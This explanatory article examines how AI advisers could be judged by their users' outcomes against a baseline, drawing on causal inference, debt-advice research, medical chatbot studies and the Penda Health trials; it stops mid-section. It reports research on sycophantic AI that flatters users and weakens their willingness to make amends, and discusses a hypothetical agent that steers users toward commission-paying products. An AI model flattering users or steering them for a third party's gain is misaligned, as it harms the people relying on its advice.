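# Judging AI Advisers by What Happens to Their Users: Comparative Outcome Reporting

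## What does it mean to judge an AI adviser by its users' outcomes?

An AI adviser is a deployed AI system whose answers people use to make decisions about their health, money, work or relationships. Some are general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and others do a single job, such as budgeting or symptom checking. Comparative outcome reporting means regularly publishing what later happens to the system's users, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is an alternative they might have relied on instead, such as a human professional, a web search, another AI or no help at all. Public bodies and research firms have published such figures on surgeons, hospitals and investment funds for decades, but for AI advisers the idea is still mostly a proposal.

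Suppose a woman owes £6,000 on two credit cards, has begun to miss payments, and asks an AI assistant whether she should take out a loan to clear them. Many people now take similar problems to AI. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), commissioned a survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026. Its *AI Consumer Research* shows that nearly half of the minority who had sought debt advice in the past year used AI in doing so. In a September 2026 poll for AdviceUK, a network of British advice organisations, 35% of adults said they had taken a money, benefits, housing or legal problem to an AI tool (*Trusted Advice When It Matters*, 2026).

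To find out whether the assistant served this woman well, someone could check whether the firm tested the model on debt questions, who reviews complaints, and whether the firm earns commission from lenders. Or they could ask a debt specialist to read the conversation and judge whether the answer was accurate and suited her circumstances, or wait a year and look at her finances.

These checks can easily give different results. A careful firm can release an assistant that gives her a bad answer, and she can misread a good answer or ignore it. In the FCA survey, people who had used AI while shopping for accounts, insurance, investments or credit cards mostly compared its advice with other sources. Between 14% and 25% of them, depending on the product, reported following the AI's suggestion.

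*Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two pilots by FCA staff that show how wide the gap can be between the grades an AI's answers receive and the decisions its users make. In one, FCA colleagues marked definitions of financial terms written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and gave over 90% of them 4 or 5 out of 5. In the other, people chose a savings account in a simulated customer journey. Those who had only a chatbot with AI-written content picked the right account less often than those who had an ordinary question-and-answer page, even if they used the chatbot a lot. Marking definitions would not have revealed this. The tasks differed, the chatbot accepted only preset questions, and the models are long out of date, so neither pilot is evidence about current assistants.

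### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine has had a vocabulary for these distinctions since 1966, when the physician Avedis Donabedian reviewed the ways of measuring how good medical care is. Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005) sorts them by what the assessor looks at:

- Structure is the setting and the means: facilities, equipment, staff qualifications, organisation, finances.
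- Process is the care itself: whether the doctor took a full history, ordered the right tests, justified the diagnosis and carried out the treatment competently.
- Outcome is what became of the patient: recovery, restored function, survival.

The firm's procedures are structure, the answer is process, and the woman's finances a year later are the outcome. An audit of a company's governance examines structure, and an audit that samples conversations examines process. The term "process audit" covers both, so it is wider than Donabedian's "process". It means any inspection of how a system is built, governed or behaves that does not track what happens to its users. A check on whether the firm honours a duty of loyalty, the obligation to put the client's interests before its own and those of third parties, is also a process audit.

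Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with scored answers, also belong under process, though they measure a model's capacity to give advice rather than the advice it actually gives users. Donabedian made the same distinction between a doctor's capacity to give care and the care the doctor actually gives, and noted that an assessor could measure capacity with hypothetical test situations. A benchmark uses the examiner's questions, but the woman with the credit cards may phrase hers badly or leave out an important fact.

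Choosing the right savings account falls somewhere between the adviser's answer and the user's outcome. Donabedian described care as an unbroken chain in which each end is a means to some further end, and he classed the intermediate ends as process. By that rule, an experiment that records what people decide is still measuring process. Ahmed and colleagues mention an earlier FCA trial in which a simple automated tool improved borrowers' repayment decisions. That is encouraging, but better decisions in an experiment don't establish that borrowers end up with less debt.

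Donabedian concluded that outcomes "remain the ultimate validators" of medical care, but that assessors should use them with discrimination and in controlled comparisons. Their great advantage is that hardly anyone disputes the value of recovery or survival, while standards of good process rest on current opinion about what good care is. But an outcome depends on the power of the available remedies and many other things besides the practitioner's skill. A debtor with no income, for example, may be insolvent within the year even after flawless advice. The relevant result may also take decades to appear. And a bad figure doesn't show where the fault lies, so a firm that learned its users were ending up deeper in debt would still have to read the conversations to find out why.

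### The effect of an adviser

The comparison is needed to separate the assistant's effect from what would have happened anyway. Suppose the woman owes £4,500 after a year, down from £6,000. The assistant deserves credit for the full £1,500 only if she would otherwise have paid off nothing. If she would have owed £5,000 without it, the assistant's contribution is £500.

Statisticians write this with two potential outcomes for the same person. In the notation of Rubin (2008), in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, a person either receives a treatment at time $t$ or does not, and someone measures an outcome $Y$ at a later time $t^*$. $Y(1)$ is the value of that outcome if she uses the adviser, and $Y(0)$ is its value, at the same later time, if she has the baseline instead. The effect of the adviser on her is

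$$Y(1) - Y(0).$$

With remaining debt as the outcome, the effect is £4,500 − £5,000 = −£500, meaning she owes £500 less. But if the alternative is a human debt adviser who would have negotiated her balance down to £4,000, the effect of using the assistant is +£500, and she is worse off, although nothing about her or the assistant has changed. Holland (1986) makes the general point in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The claim that an AI adviser "helps people" is therefore incomplete until somebody names the alternative.

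There is an obvious difficulty. She either used the assistant or she did not, so one of the two numbers never comes into existence. If $W$ is 1 for people who used the adviser and 0 for people who had the baseline, then what anyone can record is

$$Y_{\text{obs}} = W\,Y(1) + (1-W)\,Y(0),$$

and for every person one of the two terms is multiplied by zero. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. It matters less for some objects than for others. His example was a light switch: flick it, see the lamp come on, flick it back, and you feel you have seen both potential outcomes, because you assume the room is the same from one moment to the next. Nobody can return a debtor to last January with her old balance and have her try the year again.

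Analysts can instead estimate the average effect across a population. The mean of $Y(1) - Y(0)$ equals the mean of $Y(1)$ minus the mean of $Y(0)$, so the two means can come from different people, some who use the adviser and others who have the baseline. This works only if the two groups are alike in everything else that affects the outcome, so how people came to be in each group matters a great deal. Even a perfect estimate of the average doesn't show whether the assistant helped a particular user, and an average near zero is compatible with large gains for some users and large losses for others.

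Research on human debt advice shows how much subtracting a comparison group's change can alter a figure. The National Foundation for Credit Counseling, a network of American counselling agencies, had researchers track its clients' credit records. According to NFCC (2019), clients' total debt fell by almost $9,000 in the 18 months after counselling, which was $11,300 better than the change in a comparison group. The comparison group's debt must therefore have risen by roughly $2,300. A before-and-after figure would have understated the benefit here, though it would exaggerate the benefit where people tend to recover unaided. Summaries can also easily omit the baseline. The Brown School's *Credit counseling can lead to significant reduction in consumer debt*, a university announcement of the same research, reports that the counselled group "reduced their total debt by $11,341", which is almost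 certainly the difference between the groups rather than the fall in clients' debt.

AdviceUK reports a poll in which 74% of people who had received free, independent advice said that it solved their problem, improved their situation or stopped it getting worse. The poll reports outcomes but has no baseline. Some of those problems would have eased without advice, and the poll can't show how many.

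### Four choices, made again for every issue

Rubin's definition covers most of what the publisher of an outcome report has to decide: the outcome $Y$, the baseline that defines $Y(0)$, and the follow-up time $t^*$. Rubin also adds the assignment mechanism, the process by which some people got the treatment and others did not. The publisher therefore has to choose a comparison method, either randomly assigning people to use the adviser or not, or comparing users with existing non-users who resemble them. Studies of financial advice have made these choices very differently.

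| Study | Outcome | Baseline | Comparison method | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdviceUK | Clients' own view of whether advice helped | None | None | None stated |
| Ahmed and colleagues, savings pilot | Choice of the right account | Question-and-answer page | Treatment and control groups | Immediate |
| Pleasence and Balmer | Financial and general circumstances | No offer of debt advice | Randomized trial | 20 weeks |
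| Roll and Moulton | Debt and other credit-record measures | No counselling | Matched comparison group | 18 months |

Each of these choices affects the result. For the counselled Americans, the Brown School figure for revolving debt, mainly credit cards, is $3,637, about a third of the figure for total debt. *Credit Counseling and Consumer Credit Trajectories* (Roll and Moulton, 2019), the research behind those numbers, matched clients with similar people in credit records and compared how the two groups changed. It also found signs of a sharp credit shock around the time people sought counselling. People seek help when something has just gone wrong, and matching them on last year's credit record may miss it.

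Random assignment removes that worry but leaves others. Pleasence and Balmer (2007), in *Changing Fortunes*, recruited 402 people with debt problems at welfare offices in England and Wales and randomized the offer of advice. Only 234 were still in the trial 20 weeks later. With 42% of participants gone, the groups may no longer have been alike. The trial also tested the offer of advice, which some people will not take up, so its result may differ from the effect of advice on those who receive it.

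All of these are single studies. A full comparative outcome report is published regularly and uses the same definitions for every product and period, so that readers can compare advisers with each other and from year to year. It also has to be published even when the results are unflattering, which is easier for a publisher with no stake in them. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, makes such independence one of its principles.

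Repeating the measurement matters more for AI than for human advisers. The American counselling programme enrolled clients between 2013 and 2016. Its 18-month results appeared in a journal in 2019, and *Credit Counseling and Long-Term Credit Outcomes* (2022) extended the follow-up to five years. Counselling changes slowly enough for such findings to stay useful. AI companies replace their models within months, so a figure for users' finances after one year will often describe a model that nobody can use any more. Whatever method it chooses, a publisher must either shorten the follow-up and measure something less important, or keep it long and report on models that are often no longer available.

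### Who has asked for outcome evidence

An early call to judge AI by its effect on people came from medicine. In January 2024, John Ayers of the University of California San Diego and colleagues published a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA responding to President Biden's executive order on AI. The order called for a strategy on equity, safety, privacy and quality in medical AI, but the Qualcomm Institute's *Paper Calls for Patient-First Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, the university's own account, notes that the order never mentioned patient outcomes. Ayers and colleagues wanted companies to show, before bringing a tool to market, that it made a clinically important difference in how patients feel, function or survive. Digital Health Insights' *What role should patient outcomes play in AI regulation?* (2024) quotes the trial they proposed for AI systems that converse with patients,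 which would give some heart-failure patients standard care and others standard care plus the AI, then compare deaths and use of acute care.

Besides asking for more evidence, the viewpoint urged rule makers to curtail "process-centric regulations that could impede AI progress", so that outcome evidence would replace some inspection of how companies build models. It also conceded that the approach might not be necessary for every use of AI in health care. Its main example fits the argument less well than it seems to. An outside evaluation had found that a widely used sepsis warning system missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. That is a damning result, but it measures the system's accuracy, which is process in Donabedian's terms. It doesn't show whether patients in hospitals with the system died more or less often than they would have without it. President Trump revoked the executive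 order in January 2025, and the viewpoint is now mostly of interest as an early statement of the position.

In May 2026, Mondal and Bhardwaj made the broader case in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*. They collected 28 examples from education, software engineering, health care and law in which, they argue, a system did well on a standard measure but failed to do what people needed. They see three recurring faults in how these systems are evaluated. First, evaluators treat a convenient score as the real goal. For example, a health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their needs and so enrolled too few Black patients. Second, evaluators mistake people's performance with the AI's help for lasting ability. Third, they publish averages that hide failures in particular groups.

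The collection provides better evidence against benchmarks than for any claim about users' outcomes. Many of the cases concern only the AI's output, such as invented legal citations or security flaws in about 40% of a coding assistant's completions. The entry on AI-written study summaries is an inference from older research on memory. The case closest to an AI adviser is about mental-health chatbots. Trials found short-term relief of symptoms, but reviews found weak, inconsistent evidence of benefit at longer follow-up.

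What Mondal and Bhardwaj propose is to evaluate AI by "utility", the change in a person's capability to reach a goal through using the system:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}.$$

$C$ is a list of indicators, such as decision quality or retention of what was learned, and they prefer to keep it a list because a single score would hide information. An evaluator would name the people affected and their goals, choose valid indicators for each goal, and set out how the AI might help or harm over time. The evaluator would then measure the indicators and compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Developers would register the plan before deployment, and the results would go into a shared public database, which is the closest the paper comes to a standing outcome report.

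The formula resembles $Y(1) - Y(0)$ but is looser. Mondal and Bhardwaj call utility counterfactual, yet they allow $C_{\text{before}}$ to be either the person's unassisted capability at the same later time or their capability before they started. The second option gives a before-and-after change, the kind of figure that was off by $2,300 in the counselling data. Capability is also not quite the same as an outcome. The woman with the credit cards could clear her debt by following an assistant's instructions without learning anything about money, and whether that counts as success depends on what she wanted.

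They answer several objections, the most practical being that long studies of real users are expensive and cannot keep pace with model releases. They reply that harmful deployments cost more than evaluations, which is persuasive only where an evaluation would have caught the harm. They also propose cheaper methods, including simulated users who could replace months of fieldwork. They accept that a simulator may share the blind spots of the system under test, so they would calibrate it against data from real deployments before relying on it. That is sensible, but it means evaluators would still need the more expensive data before they could rely on the simulator.

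## Can an audit of how an adviser works show whether its users are better off?

An audit of how an adviser works can't show on its own whether users are better off, because that also depends on what they do with the answers and what they would have done otherwise. An audit is good evidence of benefit only where separate research has already linked what it inspects to how users fare. Such research is scarce for AI advisers. In one unusually well-studied case, a tool for clinicians in Kenya, experts rated clinicians' decisions clearly better with the tool, but researchers could not detect a change in patients' health.

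### What auditors inspect

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how outside assessors can carry out a process audit. They call it assurance, a term from accounting, because they want the assessor to help an organisation improve as well as find fault. The assessor interviews people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects. The interviews cover every stage of the system's life, from choosing the problem to monitoring the system after release. The assessor also collects the data, source code, models and documentation, then grades each stage from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". The system as a whole gets one of four ratings, the lowest of which means the assessor did not have enough access to judge.

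Each stage gets one grade for process and another for outcomes, meaning the things the team produced, such as datasets, models and test results. Kim and colleagues say they do not try to establish that a good process causes good outcomes. They rely on the widely accepted premise that design and governance shape how a system behaves. That premise is reasonable, but it concerns only the system's behaviour, not whether its users are better off.

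They tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed seven people about the housing tool, including three end-users, but nobody from the communities it would affect. An assessor could therefore grade the tool highly without learning whether anyone got a home sooner. The agency was still testing the tool, however, so there may have been no results to assess yet.

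### Scoring behaviour in simulated conversations

An auditor can also examine an adviser's answers. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, choosing which behaviours to look for by their likely effect on people. They drew 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks. Some describe helpful behaviour, such as guiding a student's reasoning, and others describe harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a teenager to keep secrets from parents. For each criterion they generated three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. One language model then played the user for up to six turns with each of the ten models tested, and another judged whether the behaviour occurred, for a total of 48,540 conversations (809 × 3 × 2 × 10).

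The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided the harmful behaviour 16.3% of the time. They often failed there by doing the student's work. These are stress tests in which the simulated user keeps pushing, so the rates don't measure how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use.

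In Donabedian's terms, this still measures process, because nobody tracks what happens to users. It is closer to outcomes than a governance review is, since the criteria come from research and expert opinion about what helps or harms people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe their scores as "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves". Their public website, however, condenses the scores into an "AI Nutrition Label" with a grade for "Overall Impact", B− for one model and C+ for another, which a visitor could easily mistake for a finding about users.

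Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe a conversation in which a simulated user is torn between a stable job with no prospects and an offer of a more promising one that means moving away from family and paying more for housing. The model first offers a framework for comparing the two. When the user loses patience and demands an answer, it says to turn the offer down. The paper counts this as a failure because the model made the choice for the user. That verdict doesn't show whether the firm answer would have left a real person better or worse off, which would depend on how the two jobs turned out. Experts don't always agree on how to judge the behaviour itself, either. On four criteria that several experts reviewed, pairs of them reached the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the criterion.

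### Real users and simulated ones

ImpactBench relies on a model to simulate users convincingly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test with real and simulated users and got very different results.

Researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which service the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Compared with the models' users, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a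 relevant condition. The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

The transcripts show where much of this was lost. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Partly as a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Many users who had seen the right condition then left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. An auditor who sampled these conversations would have noticed the missing symptoms, but not that users left correct conditions out of their answers, because a transcript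 doesn't record what someone decides after closing the chat.

Some of the gap between models and users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave longer lists had more chances to be right. The comparison between users and the control group is more reliable, because both groups were people answering the same questions.

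When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in place of real people, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores, so the simulation could not show which scenarios people would find hard. Exam questions also predicted users' performance poorly. In several cases, a model answered over 80% of the questions on a topic correctly while its users scored below 20%.

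The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all of these models date from that year. Current models are far more capable and may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues leave open whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users. ImpactBench also uses a newer model to simulate users, and its own experts rated 81% of sampled conversations as somewhat or very realistic. But a conversation that looks realistic to an expert can still differ from the one a real user would have had.

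### Penda Health

Bean and colleagues measured decisions about invented patients, but two studies at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, followed real patients. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years' training. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the medical record as the clinician fills it in, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice. Although the clinician is the one using the tool, the outcome that matters is the patient's.

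*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool's introduction at 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, and 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. After a settling-in month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer for every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (one fewer for every 14). By implication, the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

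The study's headline figure of 39,849 visits is probably a mistake, because the two groups in the paper's table add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits for the AI group where the paper lists 20,589, and those swapped digits account for the whole difference. The mistake doesn't affect the error rates, which come from the rated sample.

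Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visit. Fewer than two in five answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two kinds of measure seem only weakly connected. Doctors saw a treatment error in about half of all visits, yet more than 95% of the patients reached said they felt better. Many illnesses in primary care clear up on their own, so most of these errors would never have been visible in the patient's recovery.

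The ratings also warrant caution. The doctors judged written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

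The main measure in the follow-up trial was patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The trial was cluster-randomized, so all of a clinician's patients belonged to the same group. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed results for 9,347. Callers who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of family physicians then decided who had suffered a "treatment failure", defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

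The tool also did well when the physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Counts of particular actions were less encouraging. Among patients with a fever, for example, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group got the right antibiotic treatment, including none when none was needed. That difference is well within chance, but it shows no sign of the improvement seen in the ratings.

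Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated lower odds of failure with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups attended different clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients were in the control group and only 90 in the AI group, while at Zimmerman the numbers were 401 and 1,088. Some clinics may have sicker patients or more failures for other reasons. If the AI group used those clinics more, the tool would look bad in the totals even if it helped everywhere. Some invented numbers for two clinics show how:

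| | Share of control patients | Share of AI patients | Failures, control | Failures, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 75% | 25% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Clinic B | 25% | 75% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Both clinics | 100% | 100% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall. This pattern is inferred at Penda from where the patients were, though it fits the researchers' estimates for individual clinics, which favour the tool at 14 of the 16. Those 14 estimates are not independent confirmations, because they come from a statistical model that pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

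### Why the trial doesn't prove that the tool had no effect

The trial found no statistically significant difference in treatment failure, but that doesn't show that better decisions made no difference to patients. The interval includes both a 45% cut in the odds of failure and an 8% increase. The central estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

Agweyu and colleagues planned for enough patients to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A trial of that size will usually miss a reduction of a quarter, which could still be well worth having. Penda sees about 400,000 patients a year, so if the central estimate were right and applied to all of them, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures annually. At about 4 cents per patient, the model would cost $8 for each failure prevented, before other expenses. The trial can neither confirm nor rule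 out a benefit of that size.

Several features of the trial may also have hidden a benefit. Clinicians with and without the tool worked side by side and could pick up each other's habits. Fourteen days may have been too short for a difference to appear. Clinicians also often did not act on the advice. They followed it fully in only 19.5% of the 1,000 visits with red alerts that the panel reviewed. The researchers estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospitalisation and death, and they decided not to extend the trial.

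Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, suggests in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly when so many patients would recover anyway. He may well be right, but the trial can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the tool mainly improved the notes, which would have produced much the same results.

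### What process measures do better

An outcome reflects luck as well as the quality of the advice. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias, people's tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the decision-maker could not have foreseen it. An assistant that tells someone to put all her savings into one company's shares will look good if the price doubles. Averaging over many users evens out luck that varies from person to person, such as an unexpected illness, but it doesn't help if the assistant told thousands of people to buy the same shares. Anyone who reads the conversations can see that the advice was reckless, whatever happened to the price.

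Process measures also need far fewer cases to reveal a difference, as the health researcher Jonathan Mant argued about hospital care in 2001. The Penda figures give an idea of how many fewer. Suppose a study compares two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

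Detecting the fall in treatment errors, from about 56.6% to 49.4% of visits, would take about 750 visits per group. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group, more than fourteen times as many. Assigning clinicians rather than individual patients to the groups raises both numbers.

However, the 750 visits would establish only that the ratings differ. A process measure can replace a more expensive outcome measure only after research has linked the two. For example, if earlier trials have shown that a drug saves lives after a heart attack, then counting how many patients receive it is a fair guide to how well a hospital protects its patients. The Penda studies do not establish such a link between doctors' ratings and recovery. ImpactBench has the same gap, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call the validity of their behavioural measures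 the central question.

Outcome measures can mislead as well, especially when they depend on what patients think they need. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care after their visit, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients apparently went elsewhere when they did not get the drugs they expected. A clinic could improve this figure by prescribing more drugs than its patients need.

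Process data are also much better for finding out what has gone wrong. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the system was often too slow to give advice in time. They sped it up and began coaching clinicians who ignored the alerts, and the share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards.

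### Can outcomes reveal a disloyal adviser?

A user can be better off with an adviser that is working partly for someone else. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that companies that build or deploy AI agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, particularly in fields such as finance and health care. Agents are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Their example is an agent that favours products which earn its operator a commission and cost the consumer higher fees. The consumer is unlikely to notice, because she may never see the options the agent passed over. They doubt that disclosure is enough, since it only helps people who have the time and skill to assess it and an alternative to turn to.

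Suppose savers earn 4.0% a year with no adviser, 5.0% with an AI adviser that takes commissions, and 5.6% with the same AI when it takes none. On £10,000, they would earn £400, £500 and £560. An outcome report with "no adviser" as its baseline would correctly show that the commission-taking AI leaves its users £100 a year better off. Yet the commissions cost them £60 a year, more than a third of the £160 they could have gained. Over ten years, with compounding, the loss comes to about £955.

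The law could run into the same difficulty. Senator Mark Warner's June 2026 draft of the AI AGENT Act would prohibit an agent from benefiting itself "to the detriment of the user". The saver earning 5.0% suffers a detriment compared with earning 5.6%, but not compared with earning 4.0%.

So comparing an adviser's users with people who have no adviser can't show whether the adviser is loyal. Comparing them with users of the same adviser without the conflict of interest would largely solve the problem. The firm could randomly assign some users to a version that ignores commissions when it ranks products. Because the versions differ in nothing else, the £60 gap would measure what the commissions cost users. A regulator would probably have to require this, since few firms would volunteer to measure the harm done by their own business model. An outsider could use a competitor's commission-free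 adviser as the baseline instead, but that would mix the effect of the commissions with any difference in quality between the two systems.

The comparison also has to include what users pay. If commissions fund the service, a version without commissions may need to charge a subscription. A £60 annual subscription would cancel the gain for someone with £10,000 and leave someone with £5,000 worse off, but it would still leave someone with £50,000 much better off.

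Even a well-chosen baseline can show only how much a firm's disloyalty costs its users. The duty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose requires freedom from undisclosed conflicts of interest, so a firm that hid its commissions would breach it even if its recommendations were the best available. An auditor can find the commissions in the firm's contracts, and can find any preference for the products that pay them in the instructions the firm gives its model. But the auditor can't learn from those documents whether the arrangement costs a typical saver £60 a year or £6.

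For simple products, an auditor could estimate this more quickly by putting the same savers' questions to both versions of the adviser and comparing the interest rates on the accounts they recommend. This wouldn't show how many savers follow the advice, but it could expose steering in an afternoon, before anyone's returns came in.

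## Which outcomes count as the user's interest, and compared with what?

A year after the woman with two credit cards asked about a loan, a researcher could find out whether she liked the advice, whether she followed it, how much she owes, how secure she feels about money, and whether she has achieved what she wanted at the start. The adviser can appear to have helped by some of these measures and not by others, so the choice of measure matters, and the choice of baseline matters just as much.

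### Ratings and behaviour

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure, because an app can ask for a rating as soon as the conversation ends. By then the user knows whether the adviser was clear and polite, but not how the advice will turn out. Repeat visits and time spent in the app have the same limitation.

Users can even rate the worse adviser more highly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to study advice from sycophantic AI, which agrees with or flatters its users too readily. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where users of the forum Reddit had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with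 a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI.

After sycophantic advice, participants were more convinced that they were in the right, by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more and said they were more likely to return to it. They did not seem to notice the flattery. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they considered both kinds of AI equally objective.

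A firm that chose between these two advisers by user ratings would therefore pick the one that left people less willing to make amends. It is less certain that this harmed those people. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the advice and did not check whether anyone later apologised or lost a friend. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to hold their ground. The experiments also had no neutral adviser, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism.

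Finding out whether people follow advice at least shows whether it affected their decisions. But following bad advice is worse than ignoring it.

People can also prefer an adviser that has no detectable effect on what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a real £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, and promised to carry out the decision if the participant won. Some participants first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion.

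On seven-point scales, the AI advisers scored 5.82 for rationality and 5.64 for trustworthiness, against 4.45 and 4.35 for the human advisers. But people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the data favoured "no difference" between AI advice and no advice by a factor of only about 2.4.

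The human advisers in this experiment were ordinary participants who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. More than a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human. So the ratings don't show that people would trust an AI over a professional, or over a friend who knows them well.

The size of a donation also doesn't show whether the donor was better off. Donors have less money for themselves when they give more, and people reasonably differ about how much to give. Maier and colleagues measured behaviour, and to use that as a measure of benefit, someone would have to decide what a good donation is.

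### Money, health and how people feel about them

Records of debt, income or hospital admissions avoid some of these problems. An adviser's flattery doesn't change a credit-card balance, and a pound of debt is the same amount for every user. But records leave out what the user gave up to get the improvement. The woman might owe £1,500 less because she found a cheaper loan, or because she stopped heating her flat. Records may also leave out what she cares about most, which could be sleeping at night or no longer hiding letters from her husband.

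A validated scale can capture some of this. Researchers have tested its questions to check that people understand them and that the answers consistently measure what they are meant to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, developed one for financial well-being after interviewing people about what the term meant to them, and tested it on more than 15,000 respondents. The CFPB's *Measuring financial well-being* lists four elements: control over everyday finances, the capacity to absorb a financial shock, being on track to meet financial goals, and the freedom to make choices that allow one to enjoy life.

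The scale has ten statements. Respondents say how well six of them describe their situation, such as "I could handle a major unexpected expense", and how often the other four apply, such as "I am behind with my finances". Each answer earns between 0 and 4 points, with more points for a better situation. "Completely" earns 4 for the statement about an unexpected expense, for example, while "always" earns 0 for the one about being behind. If $r_i$ is the number of points for statement $i$, the total is

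$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_{10},$$

which runs from 0 to 40.

The scorer then looks up the total in a table. The result depends on whether the respondent is under 62 and whether she read the questions herself, because the CFPB found that people answer slightly differently by age and by method. These are some of the values for people under 62:

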